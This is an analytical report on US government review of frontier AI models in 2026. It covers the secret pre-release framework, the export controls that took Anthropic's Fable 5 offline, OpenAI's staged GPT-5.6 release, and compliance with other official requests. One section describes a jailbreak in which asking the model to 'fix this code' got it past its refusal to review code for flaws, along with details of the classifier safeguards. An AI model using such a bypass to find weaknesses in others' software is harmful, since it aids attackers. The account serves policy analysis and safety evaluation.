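The clearinghouse's legal footing is somewhat precarious. Companies that report flaws worry about being sued over what they disclose. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them, but that protection lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and, at the launch, was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A senior official admitted that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Funding was also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not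 specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### The records lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the scheme. It filed the requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director (the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy), the White House science office, the Treasury and the export-control bureau of the Commerce Department.

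The science office soon handed over 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they contained almost nothing except grey redaction boxes and the names of two officials. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

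The cyber director's office answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records and withheld all 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The government did have to supply an index of the withheld records, and the summary of that index in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) is the best available outline of the scheme.

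| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The messages show that officials were already clearing lists of partners by 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished and around the time OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request. The government said the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the cyber director's office. Developers therefore appear to propose their own customers, whom officials approve or reject.

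When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the government pointed only to the draft order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version. The draft contains discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. If those lawyers identified a statute that supports the review, the government has not said which. A purely voluntary scheme may not need one, so the question becomes pressing only if officials try to punish developers for refusing.

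#### Reasons for secrecy, and the case against

The government gave a reason for each exemption. Exemption 1 protects national security, and the government said disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage". Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps confidential, and the government relied on the 2015 information-sharing law. It invoked Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, to protect the customer lists. Exemption 5 protects legal advice, internal deliberation and communications with the president.

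Some of this is persuasive. A list of organisations that hold a powerful hacking model before anyone else would help thieves and foreign spies, and a company's customer list is ordinarily private. There is also good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass or to fall just short of the threshold. But Protect Democracy did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold.

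The case for withholding the framework itself is much weaker. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, and an official told reporters in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then, or the seven pages may mention classified thresholds. In the second case, officials could presumably have blacked out those lines and released the rest, but they maintained that no part could reasonably be separated. Three of the largest developers had reviewed a draft. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

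More broadly, Protect Democracy argues that secrecy prevents accountability, because Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and the public cannot tell whether officials favoured a company for good reasons. Deana El-Mallawany, its lead counsel, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Stan reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right has also called for publication.

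The complaint goes beyond the evidence in places. It describes officials as "deciding which models may be released", a power the order does not give them, and calls the government's 30 days exclusive, a word that does not appear in the order. The index supports only the narrower conclusion that officials approve who gets certain models early, though that is still considerable influence. Because the terms are secret, nobody outside can tell whether a company that delays a release is following an agreed procedure, granting a request or giving in to a threat.

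### The autumn turn to self-policing

On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Accord is not confined to systems that surpass humans. An executive order of the same day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

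The signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Some of the auditors are to come from outside the companies. None of this is legally binding, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

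The Accord resembles the promises that seven companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, and four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) signed both. Under the June order, government testers examine a model before its first partners receive it, whereas the Accord relies on the company's staff, auditors and directors. Signing the Accord did not formally release anyone from the government review, but a developer that would rather not show the NSA an unfinished model can now cite audits that the president has endorsed.

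On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. He did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It could become the body that calls a developer when a review goes badly, or it could have no part in reviews. The last message in the index of withheld records dates from 17 September, so the index offers no evidence on how officials reviewed the models released between October and December, or on whether the Accord changed anything.

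### What a developer must do, may do and cannot know

The June order, the Accord and GOLD EAGLE impose no duties on developers. None of them requires a developer to tell the government that a powerful model exists, submit the model for testing, wait for a result or act on one. Developers' binding duties come from other laws and include obeying formal orders such as the export control directive of 12 June.

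A developer may ask whether its model is covered, hand the model over for up to 30 days, and propose partners for early access. A company that does so gains closer contact with the agencies responsible for cyber defence, but the Congressional Research Service expected that it may also face more probing questions about the model's design, its training data and the results of attacks on its safeguards. The order provides for confidentiality and limits on use, but federal systems holding detailed information about several companies' models would still attract thieves.

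A developer cannot know in advance where the threshold lies unless officials choose to share it. It also cannot know what standard officials will use to judge its list of partners. The published documents do not explain how officials will respond to a refusal, or to a model that alarms them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can at least plan around the draft they reviewed, but a new company, or one that publishes its weights, may have to decide whether to volunteer for a review without having read the terms.

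## What happened when US officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump's order on voluntary review and before officials had written the framework it called for. Fable 5 went to the public, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and the US government and UK AISI had helped test the safeguards.

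Officials knew that the release was coming. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government did not object. Anthropic later told Axios that it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, however, several sources said the government had made clear to Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case for the new executive order. Both accounts may be true, but a company that thinks it has approval expects officials to leave it alone, while officials who think they are running a test case expect quick cooperation when something goes wrong.

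### Amazon's report and the calls of 11 and 12 June

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, had researchers testing Fable 5 within days of the launch. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described their method in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. In several further steps, some manual, they turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses in someone else's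 code.

Amazon told Anthropic what it had found. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject, Herrera and Nolan reported. The officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon's warning may not have been entirely spontaneous, since Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, according to Nolan.

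On Friday 12 June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to officials in three calls, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and did not open up the model as a whole. Bessent reportedly told him in one call that he was making a bad decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called at Trump's direction to say that Anthropic had to resolve the problem quickly and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way.

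The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could obey the ban on foreign access only by switching both models off for everyone. Amodei realised this and called Lutnick back that night. Lutnick answered that taking the models offline was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If that is accurate, officials used the ban on foreign access to get the general withdrawal they had failed to get by asking.

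### Two accounts of the same afternoon

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the fullest official account in a post on X the next day. His account is second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening, in which Sacks said he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true. Most other official statements are anonymous, as is most of Anthropic's side, apart from the company's two published posts.

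| | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Hours of talks, starting early on Friday | A call at 1 p.m. |
| The demand | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Take both models down within 90 minutes |
| The evidence | A trusted partner had shown a serious jailbreak | No details in the first call, and only spoken evidence by that evening |
| The company's answer | Amodei refused and dismissed the problem | The company never refused to fix anything |
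| The export controls | A last resort | An excessive response, probably due to a misunderstanding |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. A senior White House official spoke of "begging them for hours", and more than four hours passed between a 1 p.m. call and the letter, so both sides could be describing the same talks. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* cites Politico's sources, who described a 24-hour effort to win a voluntary withdrawal. About that much time passed between Jassy's warning and the letter, so the figure probably includes hours that officials spent talking to one another. But Axios' official placed the talks with Anthropic early on Friday, which conflicts with a first call at 1 p.m., and only the call logs could settle that.

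Anthropic's complaint about missing details is fair for the first call but weaker for the afternoon as a whole. Amazon had already told the company about the bypass, and Amodei could not have argued that it was narrow without knowing roughly what it was. Anthropic seems to have lacked any explanation of why officials considered this bypass a threat to national security. Lutnick's letter also gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report.

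Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5. It left the model running until the order came, then wrote that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall. Accounts differ on whether it also refused the other half of the demand, to repair the bypass. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was that the issue was not real and it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat, while the source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

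The 90-minute deadline matters more than the retreat. Anthropic and the government later took more than two weeks to agree on a repair, so nobody could have completed one in time. If the deadline was real, officials who told Anthropic to "fix or withdraw" the model were in effect telling it to withdraw, at least for a while.

### Did a narrow jailbreak justify withdrawal?

Anthropic bases its case on how it designed the safeguards. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when it turns to harmful hacking. The company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too, which it calls a safety margin. It therefore distinguishes minor jailbreaks from the more serious narrow harmful and universal ones. Minor jailbreaks unlock only requests in the safety margin or, sometimes, requests of uncertain purpose.

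Anthropic classified Amazon's technique as minor because it produced routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Kahn also noted that the technique did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, which is to find several flaws and chain them into a complete attack without human help.

The company's description changed slightly. On 12 June it wrote that the technique had identified a small number of known, minor flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, which bears on whether the withdrawal reduced any risk. Still, exploit code is much closer than a patch to what the safeguards are meant to prevent, and it may be what alarmed officials.

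Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious, but this assumes that the bypass gave access to the weapon, which is disputed. Fox Business reported officials' concerns in stronger terms, writing that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If so, the jailbreak was not narrow. But Moussouris, who read Amazon's paper, did not describe such a workaround. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that the researchers had tested only known or planted flaws and found no new ones in real code. Nobody has published what the five other companies found.

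Moussouris is a well-qualified witness, though Anthropic chose her. She helped negotiate export-control exemptions for defensive security work and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted, but she says her colleagues had not yet read the paper. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence about this jailbreak, though they are good evidence that defenders valued the models.

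A better argument for the officials than the one Sacks made is that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet Amazon got past them within three days with a three-word request. Officials could reasonably have wondered what else the testers had missed. However, if every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, finding one is weak evidence that a universal jailbreak is close. On the public evidence, Amazon's finding justified urgent testing and perhaps a short pause, but hardly an open-ended withdrawal.

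### Did government experts examine the jailbreak first?

CAISI and the NSA could both have examined the bypass, but no public evidence shows that either did so before Lutnick signed the letter, about a day after Jassy's call. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed", which could mean before or after the order.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, was asked about this at a House hearing in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said assessment was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not say that CAISI had examined Amazon's technique. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review, and said the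 law did not require it for this type of letter. The departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, therefore had no formal say.

After the order, experts at CAISI and the NSA examined Anthropic's proposed repairs and found the first ones inadequate. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose supposed failure had led to the order.

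### Other suggested motives

Officials may have had reasons beyond the jailbreak, the most widely repeated being that they suspected China had access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributed this to one unnamed person and could not establish which organisation was involved or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak with the company.

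The order gives the theory some support. One of the two powers Lutnick cited covers the risk of a product reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which also says that using these powers on an AI model is new. But an official who uses an export-control power has to cite a risk that fits it, so the citation does not prove that anyone in China had the model.

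Part of the suspicion probably stems from the organisations Anthropic had added to its list of approved Mythos users. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials linked to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic took several days to name the new organisations and that the administration began to review export controls during the delay.

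The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, which would explain how Lutnick could issue such an unusual order within a day. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* advised some caution, because the Post's sources were anonymous and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. Amazon's warning looks less decisive if the order was already being prepared. Even so, the White House and a source close to Anthropic have each confirmed parts of the access dispute.

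The theory that officials were punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon has the weakest support. Earlier in the year the company had refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Two days after the shutdown Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, boasted that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building. "Every passing day proves why that was the right move," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). This shows that he was pleased, but not that he had a part in the decision. Politico named seven officials who took part in the discussions, none of them from the Pentagon's leadership. Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) treated the idea as speculation,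 but added that Commerce had encouraged it by not publishing the order or its reasons.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. Tom Brown, a co-founder, spoke several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and could go through the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. The press reported that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic had come to show that it had already solved the problem, but had to make further changes after CAISI and the NSA rejected that claim.

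On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for organisations on a list attached to his letter, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time and to reconsider the licence requirements, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because Anthropic and the government could control who used it. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so reports that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with identity checks were wrong.

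Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. Fable 5 had been available for just over three days before the shutdown and was offline for more than 18 days.

The main technical change was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it does, the user receives a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The figure applies to one specific technique and does not measure how the classifier handles variations on it. Persistence also matters. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is

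1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

In practice the attempts would not be independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might detect someone making 100 of them. The company also said that any output that gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But a technique that is usually blocked is still available, only less convenient, so officials had evidently stopped insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass.

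Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only make the model less useful for defence. She was partly right. Anthropic blocked the behaviour, but the fix also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

In the June letters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, and to proactively detect and address security risks, according to Axios and to DW, which cited Reuters. Anthropic gave more detail in its own post. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised the government expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and join the planned clearinghouse for software flaws.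 It also offered computing power for government research and help in developing a voluntary industry standard.

Separately, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. It might score high on ease of discovery, since anyone could think of asking a model to fix some code.

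It is unclear which of these changes satisfied the Commerce Department. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that nobody had explained what Anthropic had done about access by foreign nationals, the formal subject of the order. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, which fits Lutnick's reported remark that the aim had been to take the models offline, and suggests that nationality was mainly a legal means of doing so.

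### Why the request failed

People close to the administration blamed Anthropic's attitude. One told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic may well have been overconfident, and officials who already distrusted it over the Glasswing list were unlikely to be patient.

But Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had complied at once with the SK Telecom request only days or weeks earlier. This suggests that attitude was not the main reason. The SK Telecom request concerned one customer, and Anthropic could grant it with little harm to its business and without admitting that anything was wrong with its product. On 12 June officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw its flagship model from what the company described as hundreds of millions of people, shortly after it had filed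 to sell shares to the public. Agreeing would also have meant accepting a standard that, in Anthropic's view, would stop every developer from releasing anything.

Officials had few ways to persuade a company facing those costs. They offered no written findings, and the two sides had not agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a model should be withdrawn. Anthropic had its own test results and its own view of Amazon's finding. Neither account mentions an offer to restore the model once it passed a particular test, or by a particular date. A request for a pause of a few days, with joint testing and a stated condition for return, would have been much easier to accept. Officials could also have raised their doubts before 9 June, while a delay would still have disrupted no customers.

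The threat of export controls did not make up for these weaknesses. Amodei kept arguing after officials told him the controls were coming. He may have thought he could still change their minds. Anthropic may also have preferred an order to a voluntary withdrawal, because it could then tell customers it had no choice and would not have to concede that the model was unsafe.

The order got results that the request had not. Anthropic withdrew both models within five hours, then built a classifier against a bypass it considered minor. It is unclear whether only force works on such a company, because the order also brought technical staff from both sides together for two weeks, which the request never did, and one case cannot separate the effect of the pressure from that of the joint work. Many of Anthropic's promises also extended testing arrangements it had joined voluntarily well before June.

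Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the path in the June order. If US officials ask a developer to withdraw a model, the developer now has reason to assume that an order may follow, even if no one mentions one.

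## Have AI companies followed other official requests?

Less than two weeks after the order against Fable 5, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Companies have complied with most of the other official requests that became public, but most of those requests were for much less than withdrawing a flagship product.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

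The national cyber director's office and the White House science office wanted OpenAI to begin with a small set of partners whom the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. (That leaves aside Kevin Hassett's claim in April that Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview for officials' sake.)

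The officials were worried about hacking. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cited a source who said that both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's published test results partly support this. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of browser flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest of three versions) was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

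Officials cited no legal power, but they did have export controls, which OpenAI knew the Commerce Department had used against Anthropic on 12 June. OpenAI could not rely on the voluntary framework that President Trump had ordered on 2 June, because officials had not yet written it. OpenAI's executives pointed this out to reporters, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, which described the result as a "very weird interim period". Quartz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed in July that the company and the administration were also still discussing whether the government might take a stake in OpenAI.

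OpenAI complied quickly. On Wednesday 24 June Altman discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told staff the same day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The limited preview began on Friday 26 June with roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI had not named, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026). CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The administration then approved a broad release, and the model became publicly available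 on 9 July.

The request therefore delayed OpenAI's broad release by 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" that Altman had predicted to staff. Fable 5 was still offline for the first five of those days, so OpenAI also gave up the chance to sell its best model without competition from Anthropic's. On the day the preview began, OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company said it was accepting the arrangement as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, and did not concede that the model was too dangerous to sell.

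The request probably changed what OpenAI did, since Altman told staff that the company would have preferred another approach. But OpenAI also said it was releasing the model in phases partly because it was uncertain about the model's abilities, so it might have chosen a milder form of phased release without the request. Neither side has published what CAISI found or what OpenAI fixed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 13 days made the model safer.

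Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got new models: "No law. No process. No oversight." The approvals also continued after the GPT-5.6 preview. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partner lists for both Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. A White House official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. That statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's description or the 28 messages about trusted partners that officials sent developers between June and September.

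### Cutting off SK Telecom

Before the Fable 5 dispute, the White House asked Anthropic to end SK Telecom's access to Mythos. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, was one of roughly 150 organisations in Project Glasswing, and US officials believed it had ties to China. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, which reproduces a Wired report, says Anthropic complied immediately.

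The public evidence for the officials' suspicion is thin. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reported that the carrier's parent, SK Group, has major business interests in China and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. Many large Asian companies do business in China, and a stake that ended 17 years ago is weak evidence of who might see a hacking model today. Officials may have had classified evidence, but SK Telecom denies the link.

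Sources disagree about when the request came. James (2026) wrote in *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* that SK Telecom joined Project Glasswing in early June and lost access days before the order of 12 June. Herrera and Nolan, writing on 18 June, quoted a source who put the request several weeks earlier. The date matters because the White House says it made an export-control threat about two weeks before the order, and that threat may have concerned SK Telecom. If it did, the threat may be why Anthropic cut the company off so promptly.

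Only one partner lost access to Mythos when Anthropic complied, but SK Telecom was a significant one, having agreed in 2023 to invest $100 million in Anthropic. Complying earned Anthropic very little goodwill. A person close to the administration told Wired that the SK Telecom dispute and Amazon's later warning had together convinced the White House that it could not trust Anthropic with its most advanced technology. Officials seem to have held the decision to include SK Telecom against Anthropic, and to have given it no credit for reversing that decision when asked.

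### American testing before British testing

In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and wanted to go first "because they're American companies".

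The security argument makes sense for a foreign company that would use a hacking model. It is weaker for a testing institute, whose findings help the developer fix its safeguards before anyone else gets the model. The official also said that the policy had been to test every new frontier model in the United States first. That could be true. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and examined GPT-6 Astra around the start of September, but US agencies may have seen both models earlier.

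Anthropic appears to have complied. It launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access, and its announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations while the company worked with the US government to widen access. No report gives the exact date of the request, so it is unclear whether it came before that launch. OpenAI's answer is unknown. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies released on 22 September. Neither company nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions for *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

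Complying did little harm to the developers, who could sell their models as before. It mostly hurt UK AISI, and possibly users. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and added that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, The Next Web reported. If Brundage is right about capacity, officials may have reduced the total testing a model got before release by putting American testers first. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth".

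British officials avoided a public quarrel but lobbied in private. When Mythos 5.1 came out, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and mentioned its recent test of OpenAI's most powerful model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credited Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, with the US reversal that the Telegraph reported on 11 October. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

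Butcher described the original request as an order, but no report names a legal power behind it. This made it easy for officials to drop the request, which they did without any public explanation. On 3 December Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), said the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". Elmore did not say which models it tests, or whether American agencies still test them first.

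### Meta, Gemma and the Pentagon

The longest delay followed a request from a regulator with clear legal powers. In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises how Meta handles Europeans' personal data, asked the company to postpone training its AI models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it was disappointed, but it postponed the training, which was due to start later that month, and put off launching its AI assistant in Europe. The commission could have ordered Meta to stop using the data and, under EU privacy law, fined it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta began the training in May 2025, about eleven months late.

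Google acted within days on a complaint from a US senator, who had no power on her own to order a model withdrawn. In late October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to the company that its Gemma model had invented a rape allegation against her, and told Google to shut the model down until it could control it. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, explaining that Gemma was meant for developers and not for answering the public's factual questions. The removal closed the most visible way to use Gemma but did little harm to Google. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, and because Gemma is an open-weight model, anyone who had downloaded it could keep running it.

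Gemma is also the only open-weight model among these cases. US and British testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot's planned release of its weights, but no public report describes either government asking Moonshot to withhold them.

Apart from the Fable 5 dispute, the clearest refusal was Anthropic's rejection of the Pentagon's contract terms, which concerned the use of models, not their release. Anthropic insisted on exemptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told every federal agency to stop using the company's models, Herrera and Nolan reported. The government also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American business. The label barred defence contractors from using the models in their work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

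### What separates compliance from refusal?

| Request | Stage | Burden on the company | Public evidence for the request | Force in reserve | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: delay AI training (2024) | Before training | High: eleven months' delay | Stated privacy objections | Orders and large fines | Complied |
| Google: shut down Gemma (2025) | After launch | Low: one website | A specific false answer | None directly | Complied in part |
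| Anthropic: accept Pentagon terms (2026) | Contract talks | High: two limits on use | Not applicable | Loss of federal business | Refused |
| Anthropic: cut off SK Telecom (2026) | After launch | Low: one partner | None | Export controls, reportedly threatened | Complied at once |
| Anthropic: fix or withdraw Fable 5 (2026) | After launch | High: flagship product | None when asked | Export controls, threatened | Did not withdraw until ordered |
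| OpenAI: limit GPT-5.6 (2026) | Before launch | Moderate: 13 days' delay | Hacking test results | Export controls, just used on a rival | Complied |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: US tests before UK tests (2026) | Around launch | Low | None | Export controls, used in June | Anthropic apparently complied; OpenAI unknown |

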